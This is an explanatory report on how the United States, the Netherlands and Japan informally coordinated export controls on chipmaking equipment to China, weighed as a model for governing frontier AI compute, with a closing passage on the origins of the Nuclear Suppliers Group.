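# Informal coordination among chokepoint states as a model for AI governance

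## What is informal coordination among chokepoint states, and why consider it for AI?

Informal coordination among chokepoint states means that a few governments, without a binding treaty, jointly restrict the supply of goods that the rest of the world cannot easily get elsewhere. Each government acts under its own law, usually through export controls, which require firms to get a licence before selling listed goods, software or know-how abroad. The governments may never publish the terms they agree on. In the best-known recent case, the Netherlands and Japan joined the United States in restricting sales of chipmaking equipment to China, under an understanding reached in January 2023.

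The practice is relevant to AI because frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) needs enormous computing power, or "compute", which comes from specialised chips that a handful of firms design and build. Governments with power over those firms could in principle withhold the chips, or attach safety conditions to them, without waiting for a worldwide treaty.

### The terms

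A chokepoint is an input with few or no substitutes, high barriers to entry and no easy workaround. These criteria come from *Challenges to Chokepoints* by Dylan, a former policy lead at the UK AI Security Institute who interviewed former US and Dutch officials. The usual example is the machine that prints the finest circuits onto silicon, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. A chokepoint state has legal power over the firms that supply a chokepoint. The Netherlands is one because ASML needs a Dutch licence to ship such a machine to China.

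Plurilateral coordination is joint action by a small, selected group of three or more states. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites "Wassenaar minus one", an effort by like-minded countries to align their controls on technologies not on the established international lists.

An informal agreement is an understanding between governments that is not a binding treaty and that they may never publish. One example is the 2023 equipment deal, which some officials preferred to call an "understanding", according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. A formal regime is a standing arrangement with members, published rules and a set way to make decisions, but it need not be a treaty. For example, the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members keep common control lists for arms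 and for goods with both civilian and military uses, rests only on political commitments.

### Who holds each step of the AI chip supply chain

Engineers write code describing what a chip should do, and electronic design automation (EDA) software converts it into a layout that a factory can print. For the 3-nanometre generation (the figure is a label, and smaller means newer), factories impose more than 25,000 design rules, too many for any team to check by hand. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) explains that customers rarely leave the three big vendors because the tools run in sequence, so a designer who swaps one must repeat every later stage, and because factories insist on particular tools for the final checks. Two of the vendors, Synopsys and Cadence, are American, and the third, Siemens EDA, is the American arm of a German group. China is working on a full set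 of its own tools. *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools* (Li, 2026) reports that the Chinese vendor Empyrean has been entering verification, placement and routing, and logic optimisation through acquisitions.

American companies also lead in designing the processors that train and run AI models. Epoch AI, a research institute, attributes most of the world's AI compute to Nvidia's chips and much of the rest to Google's and Amazon's.

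A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating, and shorter wavelengths draw finer features. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light to make chip generations from about 40 down to 7 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light for generations at 5 nanometres and below. An EUV light source alone has more than 450,000 components. The mirrors come only from Zeiss, a German company, so the Dutch chokepoint depends on a German one.

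Between exposures, other machines lay down thin films (deposition), carve the pattern (etching) and measure the result (process control). US firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are strongest in these tools. Japanese firms dominate the tools that process the light-sensitive coating and the electron-beam tools used to make masks, the templates that carry the pattern.

Fabrication happens in foundries, which are factories that make chips designed by other companies. Orders for AI processors kept the 5/4-nanometre and 3-nanometre lines of Taiwan's TSMC fully booked in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026).

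The remaining component is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. SK hynix led Samsung comfortably in this market in the second quarter of 2026 (The Korea Herald, *Samsung narrows gap with SK hynix in HBM market in Q2*, 2026). But Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein, based on Korean export statistics, that Samsung moved ahead in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion of sales against $7.6 billion. Whichever company leads, South Korea holds this step, because both companies answer to its government.

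| Step | Main suppliers | States with legal power over them | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, over 85% together | United States (Germany for Siemens) | Kundojjala and colleagues |
| Chip design | Nvidia, over 60% of AI compute | United States | Epoch AI |
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | Netherlands | Dylan |
| Immersion DUV lithography | ASML dominant, Nikon its only rival | Netherlands, Japan | Dylan |
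| Other equipment | US firms dominant in deposition, etching and process control; Japanese firms in coating and mask tools (2023) | United States, Japan | CSIS |
| Fabrication | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% of foundry revenue (second quarter of 2026) | Taiwan, South Korea, China | TrendForce |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% of revenue (second quarter of 2026) | South Korea, United States | The Korea Herald |

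The foundry figures cover chips of every generation. TrendForce attributes the recent growth of SMIC, the Chinese company in third place, to demand from the PC and notebook industry and to demand for the less advanced chips used alongside AI processors. SMIC's 5.4 percent share therefore probably overstates its position in the most advanced chips.

### How US law reaches other countries' firms

Export controls ordinarily apply to what leaves a country's own territory. Two US rules, both administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, extend them to goods that foreign firms make abroad, so American power over the supply chain goes well beyond American companies.

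The de minimis rule applies US export controls to a foreign product if American content exceeds a set share of its value, 25 percent for most destinations. The Bureau can lower the threshold for particular goods. In October 2023 it set the threshold at 0 percent for certain immersion DUV machines bound for advanced chip production, so a single American component was enough to bring a machine that ASML builds in the Netherlands under US licensing.

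Under the foreign direct product rule, Washington can require a licence for the sale of a foreign-made product that results directly from US technology or software, or from equipment that itself does. A chip made in Taiwan can therefore be covered even if it contains no American parts, because its designer used American software and the factory used American etching tools. The December 2024 version went further for chipmaking equipment. It covers any foreign-made tool that contains even one US-origin integrated circuit, and it counts a circuit as US-origin if US machines were used to make it. CSIS concluded that effectively every chip in the world meets that test.

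ASML's ties to the United States show why these rules are effective. Its subsidiary Cymer builds the EUV light source in San Diego, its largest research base outside Europe is in Connecticut, and it makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. Allied governments have no comparable instrument, although China has recently given itself the power to apply export controls abroad. Each extension of the US rules also gives foreign firms another reason to design American parts out of their products, a long-term drawback that worried some of the US officials Dylan interviewed.

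The US government can block sales at steps in the chip supply chain where no American firm competes. For example, EUV lithography machines have only one supplier, and two governments can block its sales.

### When one refusal is enough

The steps in the chain complement one another. A finished AI processor needs software, a design, lithography, etching, a foundry and memory, and a surplus of one cannot make good the absence of another. Suppliers within a step are substitutes, since a factory that cannot buy from one may buy from the next. In symbols, the output of the whole chain is

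Y = min(S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ),

where each S is the total that all the suppliers of one step deliver between them.

To stop the chain, a government has to cut off supply at one step. If a single firm supplies that step, its government can do this alone. If several firms supply it, the others can sell what the first has stopped selling, which is called backfilling. This cancels the restriction unless the other suppliers' governments also refuse. So the smallest group of governments that can deny someone the chain is one that covers all the capable suppliers of a single step.

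That group has only one member for EUV machines. When the Dutch government stopped licensing exports of ASML's EUV scanners to China in 2019, no other company sold them. Canon has spent years developing nanoimprint, which stamps the circuit onto the wafer, but the stamps wear out too quickly, and analysts do not expect the method to replace EUV soon for the most advanced chips.

Two firms make immersion DUV machines, ASML in the Netherlands and Nikon in Japan. If only one of the two governments had banned sales to China, Chinese factories could have ordered from the other country's firm. Both governments also have a strong commercial reason to allow sales, since by Dylan's figures China accounted for 45 percent of immersion DUV sales in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024. An effective ban therefore requires the Netherlands and Japan to act together, or the United States to bind both through its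 own rules.

For deposition and etching tools, using the chokepoint could attract new suppliers and quickly end an apparent American monopoly. In October 2022 the United States restricted 11 types of advanced equipment that had no foreign substitute. Dutch and Japanese firms had skills close to those required, but developing a rival product would cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions, for a small share of a market that American firms already dominated. The restrictions gave them a reason to enter by removing American competitors from the Chinese market. CSIS judged that China would probably have needed decades to replace the American tools by itself, but as little as a year or two with help from either country. The United States therefore needed a promise that Dutch and Japanese suppliers would not replace the restricted American tools, as well as limits on lithography. CSIS's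 sources confirmed that the 2023 understanding contained both.

The formula is too strict in one respect, because production steps can partly substitute for one another, though this is more expensive and lowers quality. Chinese chipmakers, for example, had been using American deposition and etching equipment to compensate in part for the EUV machines they could not buy, and the Dutch had long complained about this. Restricting a single step therefore tends to slow an advanced chip industry rather than halt it, so a coalition that wants a larger effect has to restrict neighbouring steps too, which requires more governments.

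Being able to stop the supply chain does not necessarily give a state bargaining power. A Dutch halt to EUV deliveries would hurt the United States badly, but it would also wreck ASML's business, and Washington could retaliate through finance or security.

### Why governments choose informal deals

Governments with this kind of power could still write a treaty. In 1991 the political scientist Charles Lipson gave four reasons why they so often prefer not to. They may want to avoid a formal and visible pledge, avoid ratification at home, keep the freedom to revise terms as circumstances change, or settle the matter quickly. Lipson added that an informal promise puts less of a government's reputation at stake, so partners have less reason to rely on it.

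The equipment understanding fits Lipson's account closely. Chinese firms were buying machines as fast as they could before new controls arrived, so speed mattered. The three governments said little about the terms, probably, according to CSIS, to make China less inclined to retaliate. Some of the changes could remain secret permanently, since the Dutch authorities might move certain licence applications from "case by case" review to a "presumption of denial" without publishing anything.

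In 2013, Felicity Vabulas and Duncan Snidal extended the question from single agreements to standing groups. They described informal intergovernmental organisations, such as the G7, which have recognised members and regular meetings but no founding treaty or independent secretariat. They argued that states choose this form when they value flexibility, close control over information and a quick response to events, and accept the burdens of a formal organisation when they need binding commitments or a neutral administrator. An equipment coalition would benefit from flexibility, but whether it can manage without a neutral administrator depends on how much its members need to check on one another.

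Neither theory explains why some governments have so much to withhold. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's 2019 work on "weaponized interdependence" does. Global networks of finance, information and production tend to concentrate in a few hubs, and a state with jurisdiction over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off, provided domestic law lets the state give orders to the hub. For example, the Netherlands could restrict immersion DUV machines in 2023 because an EU regulation lets member states control unlisted goods on grounds of public security, and Japan acted under a 1949 statute. But the EU and its members have no equivalent of the US Entity List, which imposes licence requirements on named foreign companies. According to CSIS, missing powers are only part of the reason allies have lagged behind Washington, and enforcement capacity and willingness also matter.

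Weymouth's *Digital Disintegration* (2025) instead puts firms at the centre. It argues that a few companies, including Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, control access to AI's technical foundations, and that trade rules written for states do little to constrain them. Governments respond by forming "techno-blocs", flexible groupings that include the companies. Unilateral action falls short because chips, talent, energy and capital are spread across countries. The disagreement with Farrell and Newman matters for any proposal that depends on chokepoint states. If the hub firms obey their governments, an understanding among three governments settles what three industries will do, but if Weymouth is right that the firms remain independent centres of power, the governments have to bargain with them too. The export-control record supports the government-centred view on licences, since a company cannot lawfully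 ship without one, but leaves Weymouth's argument intact where no licence applies.

### Why frontier AI attracts the model

Three features of frontier AI make the approach tempting. First, its hardware has few suppliers, as the map of the chain shows, so five or six governments could cover nearly all of them. Second, the inputs are physical, so officials can stop a lithography machine at a border. Third, the machine still needs engineers and spare parts after it arrives.

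The third feature is speed. Epoch AI finds that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or roughly 36-fold every three years. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement can take three years to add one item to their lists. The United States, through its own regulations, issued major rounds of chip controls in October 2022, October 2023, December 2024 and January 2025.

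This kind of coordination suits trained models less well than chips. A trained model is a file, so it can be sent without being physically shipped. In January 2025 the United States created a control category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but officials cannot inspect a download as they can a crate. The existing arrangements are also meant to keep equipment from a rival, whereas a safety agreement would have to restrain the members' own developers as well.

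Three tests help in judging whether informal coordination could work for AI governance. Credibility is whether members and outsiders believe that governments will carry out their promises and threats. Secrecy makes credibility harder to earn, because nobody can hold a government to a text they have not seen. Durability is whether the coordination survives changes of government, markets and technology. Members can revise an informal deal quickly, but they can also abandon it quickly. Legitimacy is whether those affected have good reason to accept the group's right to decide. Most states supply no chokepoint and so have no say in the group's decisions.

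## How did the United States, the Netherlands and Japan agree to restrict chipmaking equipment, and who set the terms?

The United States pressed for the restrictions, acted first, and later extended them on its own authority. The Netherlands and Japan chose the legal form and, for most of 2023, how quickly sales to China stopped. None of the three governments has published the understanding they reached in January 2023, so the evidence comes from their national rules, trade figures, and what officials have since told researchers and journalists.

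### The United States acts first

The first Trump administration began pressing the Dutch government in 2019 to keep ASML's EUV machines out of China, according to Bloomberg's *US Pressured Netherlands to Block China-Bound Chip Machinery* (2024). The Dutch could comply without a new law because the Wassenaar control list already covered lithography machines that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres. ASML therefore needed a Dutch licence for every EUV export, and each Wassenaar member decides for itself whether to grant one. The Dutch government stopped granting them for China. ASML went on selling China its immersion DUV machines, which use light of exactly 193 nanometres and so fell outside the list.

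On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration introduced much broader rules to stop Chinese-owned factories from making advanced chips. The rules covered processors at 16 nanometres or below, working memory at 18 nanometres or below, and storage memory with 128 or more layers. Sellers needed a licence to supply any customer in China with the 11 types of equipment used only by factories making advanced chips, and the Commerce Department would normally refuse one if the customer was Chinese-owned. For equipment that can also make older chips, the need for a licence depended on the factory. CSIS gives the example of SMIC, whose 14-nanometre plants could buy neither kind of equipment, while its 28-nanometre plants could still buy the general-purpose tools. The rules also barred Americans from helping with advanced chip production in China without a licence.

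The October package included the foreign direct product rule, but the administration applied it only to chips. For machinery, it instead kept pressing allies to impose their own restrictions on firms such as ASML and Tokyo Electron (Swanson, 2023, *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology*). One US official told Reuters that the American controls would "lose effectiveness over time" if other countries did not join.

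The United States had consulted its allies beforehand but did not wait for them. CSIS says this was because Chinese firms were stockpiling equipment and because the administration wanted to show that it would share the costs it was asking allies to bear. Alan Estevez, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, said that month that allies had kept asking the United States to have "skin in the game", and he called the new rules a "down payment". In December 2022 Commerce also put Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's leading maker of lithography machines, on the Entity List. CSIS thought this probably helped persuade the Dutch and the Japanese, because the company most likely to replace their machines in China would find it harder to get foreign parts and expertise.

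### The understanding of 27 January 2023

In January 2023 Biden met the Japanese and Dutch prime ministers, Fumio Kishida and Mark Rutte, separately and urged both to tighten their controls. On 27 January Dutch and Japanese officials came to Washington for talks led by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. The White House confirmed that the talks had covered the "safety and security of emerging technologies", but would not say whether there was a deal. The next day Swanson reported, citing people familiar with the agreement, that both countries would bar some shipments of their most advanced machinery to China.

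The parties disclosed little, according to Durbin and Madhani (2023) in *Biden's huge computer chips campaign against China has won over the Dutch and Japanese*. Rutte had told a press conference that his government would speak about the subject only "in a very limited way". Two days after the meeting, ASML said it knew no details of the agreement or of its effect on the company.

The Dutch and Japanese governments wanted secrecy mainly because they feared Chinese retaliation. China's ambassador in The Hague told a Dutch newspaper that March that China "won't just swallow this". Without an acknowledged deal, each government could present its rule as its own security decision that applied to all destinations. A signed text aimed at China would also have fitted badly with the Wassenaar Arrangement, to which all three countries belong and whose founding document rules out measures directed against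 any particular state.

CSIS believes that the White House would have liked a signing ceremony but gave it up because its partners wanted discretion. Secrecy was also useful at the World Trade Organization, where China had opened a dispute over the American controls. In April 2023 Chinese officials urged the three countries to notify the organisation of their plans, a request that is easier to ignore when no agreement has been published.

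The disadvantage was that companies and parliaments could not tell what their governments had promised. Some details were also still unsettled. Emily Benson, a trade specialist at CSIS, told Swanson that the three countries' restrictions might take months or years to match.

### Three legal systems

The legal side was easy for the United States because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control goods by regulation, even if they appear on no international list.

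The Dutch government had to find a legal basis for restricting immersion DUV machines. The EU's list of controlled goods largely copies the Wassenaar list, and adding such controls across the EU requires the consent of all member states. ASML believed the Dutch parliament would have to pass a new law. CSIS, writing soon after the January meeting, expected the government to rely on Article 4 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which lets a member state require licences for unlisted goods that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. CSIS also suggested that American officials had stressed the link between advanced chips and China's nuclear and missile programmes partly to remind the Dutch of this option.

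The Dutch chose Article 9 instead, the public-security clause. A Dutch decree implementing it lets the trade minister create a national control list by ministerial order, without a vote in parliament or the agreement of other EU members. The minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced the plan on 8 March 2023 in a letter to the lower house (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking*, 2023). She wrote that she would have preferred to act through Wassenaar and would submit proposals there, but that Russia could block them. Other EU members could copy the Dutch control under Article 10, though she doubted many would do so quickly, since few countries have such equipment.

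Schreinemacher gave three aims in the letter: to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, to avoid unwanted long-term dependencies, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. She mentioned conversations with "international partners" but named neither the United States nor China.

Japan relied on the broad purposes of its 1949 foreign trade law, which include maintaining international peace and security. In March 2023 it announced controls on 23 types of equipment, including tools for deposition, etching, cleaning and lithography. They took effect on 23 July, and the Dutch order followed on 1 September. The trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said Japan did "not have one particular country in mind". As CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* points out, because Japan tried to avoid singling out China, its licence requirement covered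 more countries than the American one.

Because the wording was country-neutral, its effect on China depended on the officials who decide on licences. When the MP Derk Jan Eppink asked Schreinemacher why she had not named China, she replied that Dutch export policy is country-neutral and that officials consider the product, the end user and the destination in each case. He also asked whether every licence would become a kind of international horse-trading. She answered that the government would judge each application nationally and on its own merits (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Eppink*, 2023). Eight months later the United States intervened directly over particular shipments.

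The allied rules were also narrower than the American ones. Kevin Wolf, a former senior Commerce official, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that the deal would not stop Dutch or Japanese citizens from supporting advanced chip production in China, and would not include an equivalent of the Entity List or controls specific to China's own production of chipmaking equipment. Dutch and Japanese companies could therefore still sell China goods and services that their American competitors could not. Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan would not review license applications with a presumption of denial. In *Choking on Export Controls?*, Kilcrease (2025) called the joint controls a political success but only a "single tactical victory", because the two allies never matched every American restriction.

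### The overlay threshold

The Dutch order covered only the immersion DUV machines with the best overlay. Overlay is how precisely a machine aligns a new pattern with one already on the wafer. An immersion machine cannot print the finest features of an advanced chip in one exposure, so the factory splits the pattern across several, and misalignment between them can spoil the circuit. The specific measure is "dedicated chuck overlay", the alignment error when the same machine prints both patterns.

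The text of the order, in the Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), the government gazette, contains three conditions for a machine of this kind. Its light must have a wavelength of 193 nanometres or more, it must be able to print features of 45 nanometres or less, and its overlay error must be 1.50 nanometres or less. The order uses the standard formula for the smallest printable feature:

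minimum feature size = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and K is a constant that the order sets at 0.25. ASML's immersion machines have an aperture of 1.35, so the result is 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nanometres, which is below the 45-nanometre limit. The Wassenaar list has the same limit but a larger constant, so it does not cover these machines. The Dutch could therefore control immersion machines by changing one constant, and use the overlay condition to restrict the control to the most precise models.

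Those models were ASML's NXT:2000i, NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. The order also covered some deposition equipment, protective films for EUV masks, and related software and know-how. The ministry expected only 24 licence applications at the start and 20 a year afterwards, because very few Dutch companies make such equipment.

On 17 October 2023 the United States extended its own controls to immersion machines with an overlay error above 1.50 and up to 2.4 nanometres if the buyer would use them to make advanced chips. This brought in the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. Under the 0 percent de minimis rule, ASML had to ask Washington for permission to ship machines that the Dutch government had chosen not to restrict. Curaçao Chronicle's *Dutch politicians angered by U.S. move to block ASML exports to China* reported that members of CDA, D66 and Volt questioned Schreinemacher and wanted the cabinet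 to defend ASML more strongly.

The American claim would lapse if the Dutch adopted the same control. Reinette Klever, by then the Dutch trade minister, adopted it on 6 September 2024, adding machines with an overlay error above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres to the Dutch list from the next day. ASML said in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) that under the American regulations it would now apply to the Dutch government instead of the US government for licences to export the two older models, and called this "a technical change". In the explanatory note to the amendment, published in the Staatscourant as *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024), the ministry estimated nine applications at first and five a year after that.

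| Machine | Overlay error | ASML models | Who licenses exports to China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | Not a criterion | All | Netherlands, which has refused since 2019 | Bloomberg |
| Most precise immersion DUV | 1.50 nm or less | NXT:2000i, 2050i, 2100i | Netherlands, from 1 September 2023 | Staatscourant, Dylan |
| Older immersion DUV | Above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm | NXT:1970i, 1980i | United States from October 2023, for advanced chip production; Netherlands from 7 September 2024 | Dylan, ASML |

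Klever described the extension as her own decision, "for reasons of security", and said technological advances had made these exports riskier. That may be true, but the Dutch band is identical to the one Washington had set eleven months earlier. The Hague regained control over the licences by accepting the American threshold, and kept some discretion over how to use them. The ministry emphasised that officials would assess each application separately and that the measure was not an export ban (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024).

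### The machines that kept arriving

ASML expected shipments of its most advanced immersion machines to China to stop almost a year after the January understanding. Chinese chipmakers used that time to stockpile. According to a Financial Times analysis cited by CSIS, Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, and most of them came from the Netherlands and Japan.

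Shipments continued after the Dutch order took effect on 1 September. ASML had obtained licences for its restricted models. According to Caixin's *ASML Says It Can Ship Restricted Chipmaking Gear to China* (2023), the company said it could deliver them until the end of the year but did not expect licences from January. Dylan dates the licences to September 2023 and says they ran through January 2024.

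Chinese customs recorded 21 lithography machines from the Netherlands in October 2023 and 16 in November, the South China Morning Post reported. These counts overstate the number of restricted machines because they include older systems that needed no licence. The machines cost $672.5 million in October and $762.7 million in November, so the average price rose from about $32 million to about $48 million. This suggests that a larger share of the November deliveries were advanced models.

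China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023. According to Bloomberg, it was 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023, 24 percent in the second and nearly half in the third. For immersion DUV machines alone, China's share rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 45 percent in 2023, by Dylan's figures.

American concern about ASML's sales to China grew after Huawei released a smartphone with a 7-nanometre processor, which SMIC had made using ASML immersion machines. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo complained to ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, in November 2023. Late in the year National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan called the Dutch government, and Dutch officials told the Americans to contact ASML directly. At Washington's request, the company cancelled shipments of a limited number of machines for which it held licences. The Dutch government also withdrew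 part of a licence for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which affected a small number of customers in China, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024). The 2023 order lets the minister withdraw a licence for reasons of foreign and security policy.

The two governments disagreed about whether the shipments had broken a promise. One former US official told Dylan that the Dutch commitment had been "garbled or misunderstood or not totally embraced". Yet Dylan found that the governments had fully agreed in advance on the timetable for carrying out the January deal, so it presumably allowed some continued sales. The volume of sales seems to have surprised everyone except ASML and its customers. Dutch officials had not expected so many, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded Wennink in person. According to a US official, Wennink had responded to American criticism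 by blaming the Dutch government.

It is also unclear when the Dutch government approved the licences. TechNode (2023) reported an analyst's view that it had approved most of the November deliveries by the end of 2022 or early 2023. If so, it was honouring approvals given before or around the time of the January meeting, and the American complaint looks weaker. But if the approvals date from September, the government knew about the understanding when it issued them. Either way, it cancelled licences soon after the United States learned of them, which suggests that Washington received no routine notice under the understanding of what its partners were licensing.

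China kept importing Dutch lithography machines after shipments of the restricted models stopped. TrendForce's *China Imports 32 Lithography Systems in 2 Months* (2024) reported 32 more machines, worth $1.057 billion, in January and February 2024. Their value was more than three times that of imports in the same months of 2023, though about 45 percent less than in the previous quarter.

### Further requests, and the rules of December 2024

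American requests continued in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that Washington had asked Japan in early March to expand its equipment controls, was pressing South Korea to curb sales of chipmaking tools to China, and wanted the Dutch to stop ASML from repairing machines it had already sold there.

On 2 December 2024 the Commerce Department placed 140 more companies on the Entity List, restricted high-bandwidth memory, and extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment. The effect on each ally depended on whether it had matching controls. The United States left direct exports from the Netherlands and Japan to those governments' own licensing systems. Dylan describes the main effect on ASML as American control over the re-export of its machines from third countries. South Korea had no equivalent controls, so the rule covered Korean equipment and memory even when a Korean firm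 sold them from South Korea. Washington left open an exemption if Seoul adopted equivalent controls.

The Dutch had faced the same choice in October 2023, between licensing the goods themselves on American criteria and having Washington license them. This pressures an ally but differs from a simple order, because an ally that complies can still decide individual cases through its own licensing office.

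The Netherlands added certain measuring and inspection equipment to its export control list from 1 April 2025, but this did not satisfy Washington. Van Gerven (2025), in *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs*, reported that the Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler had threatened unilateral action if countries including the Netherlands and Japan did not tighten their controls. By 2026, members of Congress were considering the MATCH Act, which would ban all immersion DUV exports to China.

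### What former officials told an interviewer

The most direct evidence on who set the terms comes from Dylan's 2026 interviews with senior former US and Dutch officials who took part in the negotiations. Dylan treated ASML as a "most likely" case of leverage, meaning the ability to change or limit what a leading power decides, because few companies are harder to replace. If control over ASML gave the Netherlands no leverage over the United States, governments with weaker chokepoints should not expect any.

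Dylan asked whether the Netherlands would have restricted immersion DUV machines on the same timetable without American pressure, and the coded answers supported the conclusion that it would not have. One former US official said that "the Netherlands was doing this because the United States was forcing them to". Dutch policy at the time supports this. The government had become warier of China, but its strategy focused more on reducing dependence on Chinese imports than on restricting exports. The country also had much to lose, since ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU.

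Dylan recorded every reason that former officials gave for not applying the foreign direct product rule to Dutch machines from the start. One official called the rule a "pistol on the table", and several regretted not moving faster. The worry that foreign firms would redesign their products to avoid American parts played some role, but the main reason was the Biden administration's commitment to its alliances. Sullivan has said publicly that with allies "you work with them rather than coerce them". No former US official mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

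Two months before the January meeting, Schreinemacher said that the United States could not simply impose changes, "because the Americans need us too". By this account, American officials agreed that they needed the Dutch but did not expect them to withhold anything in return. One interviewee found Dutch retaliation "sort of hard to imagine".

From this Dylan derives three conditions that a middle power must meet to have real leverage:

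1. It controls an asset that the leading powers cannot easily replace.
2. Losing access to that asset would cost the leading power more than it would cost the middle power.
3. It can withstand escalation for long enough to matter, whether the leading power escalates within the same supply chain or in another field, such as finance or security.

The Netherlands clearly meets the first condition. It probably fails the second, since a halt to EUV deliveries would badly damage both sides. It fails the third because ASML and Dutch security both depend on the United States.

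The interviews cover only one negotiation and include no Japanese officials. Participants described their own decisions, in some cases more than three years later, and former US officials have some reason to remember their restraint as generosity. Counting the reasons participants mention is also a poor way to measure how much each one mattered. Commitment to alliances is hard to separate from Dutch influence, because an official who values an ally's voluntary cooperation is also considering that the ally could refuse. The interviews are therefore better evidence that nobody feared a cut-off of ASML machines than that Dutch control of ASML made no difference.

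### What the Dutch obtained

Some evidence suggests that the Dutch got something in return. The October 2022 rules caused losses for American firms, especially Lam Research, before any ally had acted, and they addressed the long-standing Dutch complaint about American deposition and etching tools in Chinese factories. Former officials told Dylan that the rules were a bet that the Dutch would then agree quickly. But Washington would not have imposed them without expecting a serious effect on Chinese chip production, so they were at most partly a concession. Dutch reluctance may have influenced the timing and presentation of the rules more than their content.

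The delay was worth more commercially. ASML sold its most advanced immersion machines to China for most of a year after the January understanding, and China's share of its sales doubled. The governments had agreed the timetable in advance, but the Dutch may have influenced it by negotiating for a slow one. The gain was still limited. The Hague withdrew part of a licence within weeks of American objections, and the US rule of October 2023 had already taken control over exports of the next group of machines away from the Dutch.

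The Dutch also gained some protection against Chinese retaliation. Their own rule did not name China, and the October 2023 rule let them argue that Washington had forced the matter. China's first responses fit this explanation. By the spring of 2023 it had threatened the Netherlands and formally complained to it, but the concrete steps that CSIS lists, such as a cybersecurity review of the memory maker Micron and a trade dispute over the October controls, were aimed at the United States or its companies. But the United States had imposed the broadest restrictions and would probably have been the main target anyway. Dutch ministers later relied less on neutral language. In February 2024 Schreinemacher's successor as trade minister, Geoffrey van Leeuwen, wrote openly that China was seeking Dutch lithography expertise for its military development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government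 minister talks about China's military advantage*.

Japan's bargaining position is harder to assess. Its 2023 list was long and applied to every destination, but the government said it expected little effect on Japanese companies' earnings and did not publicly commit to refusing licences for China. Japan may have made a large legal change while keeping considerable freedom over sales. The United States asked for wider Japanese controls less than eight months after the first ones took effect, which suggests that it also thought Japan had kept this freedom.

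## What does the Nuclear Suppliers Group show about a suppliers' club?

The chip-equipment understanding is less than four years old, too recent to show how this kind of coordination develops over time. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) dates from 1975 and began in a similar way. A few governments whose firms sold a dangerous technology met in secret, at American urging, and agreed on rules that were not legally binding. The group is now a formal regime with 48 member governments, published guidelines and a yearly meeting. Historians can read many of its early records, which show what governments demanded in return for joining.

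### The gap in the treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, lets its members sell nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons only under safeguards. These are inspections and accounts that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts the material to bombs. Article III.2 applies the same condition to equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making or processing such material, but the treaty does not define the phrase. From 1971, fifteen supplier states met informally in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to agree on what it covered. They produced a "trigger list" of items whose export triggers the demand for safeguards. According to the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), the states agreed that their decisions would not be legally binding, and each declared that it would apply the list through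 its own laws.

*Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (2026), delivered on behalf of the NSG, notes that Article III.2 leaves out technology, such as reactor designs, and equipment with both industrial and nuclear uses. France, a major exporter, had also refused to sign the treaty and did not belong to the Zangger Committee.

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. The reactor had no safeguards, partly because Canada had agreed to the transfer before the IAEA existed (Stewart, *Finally a functional regime*, 2025). The United States had provided heavy water for India's nuclear work. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too, according to a memo in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974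 Initiative* (2014).

### What France asked for

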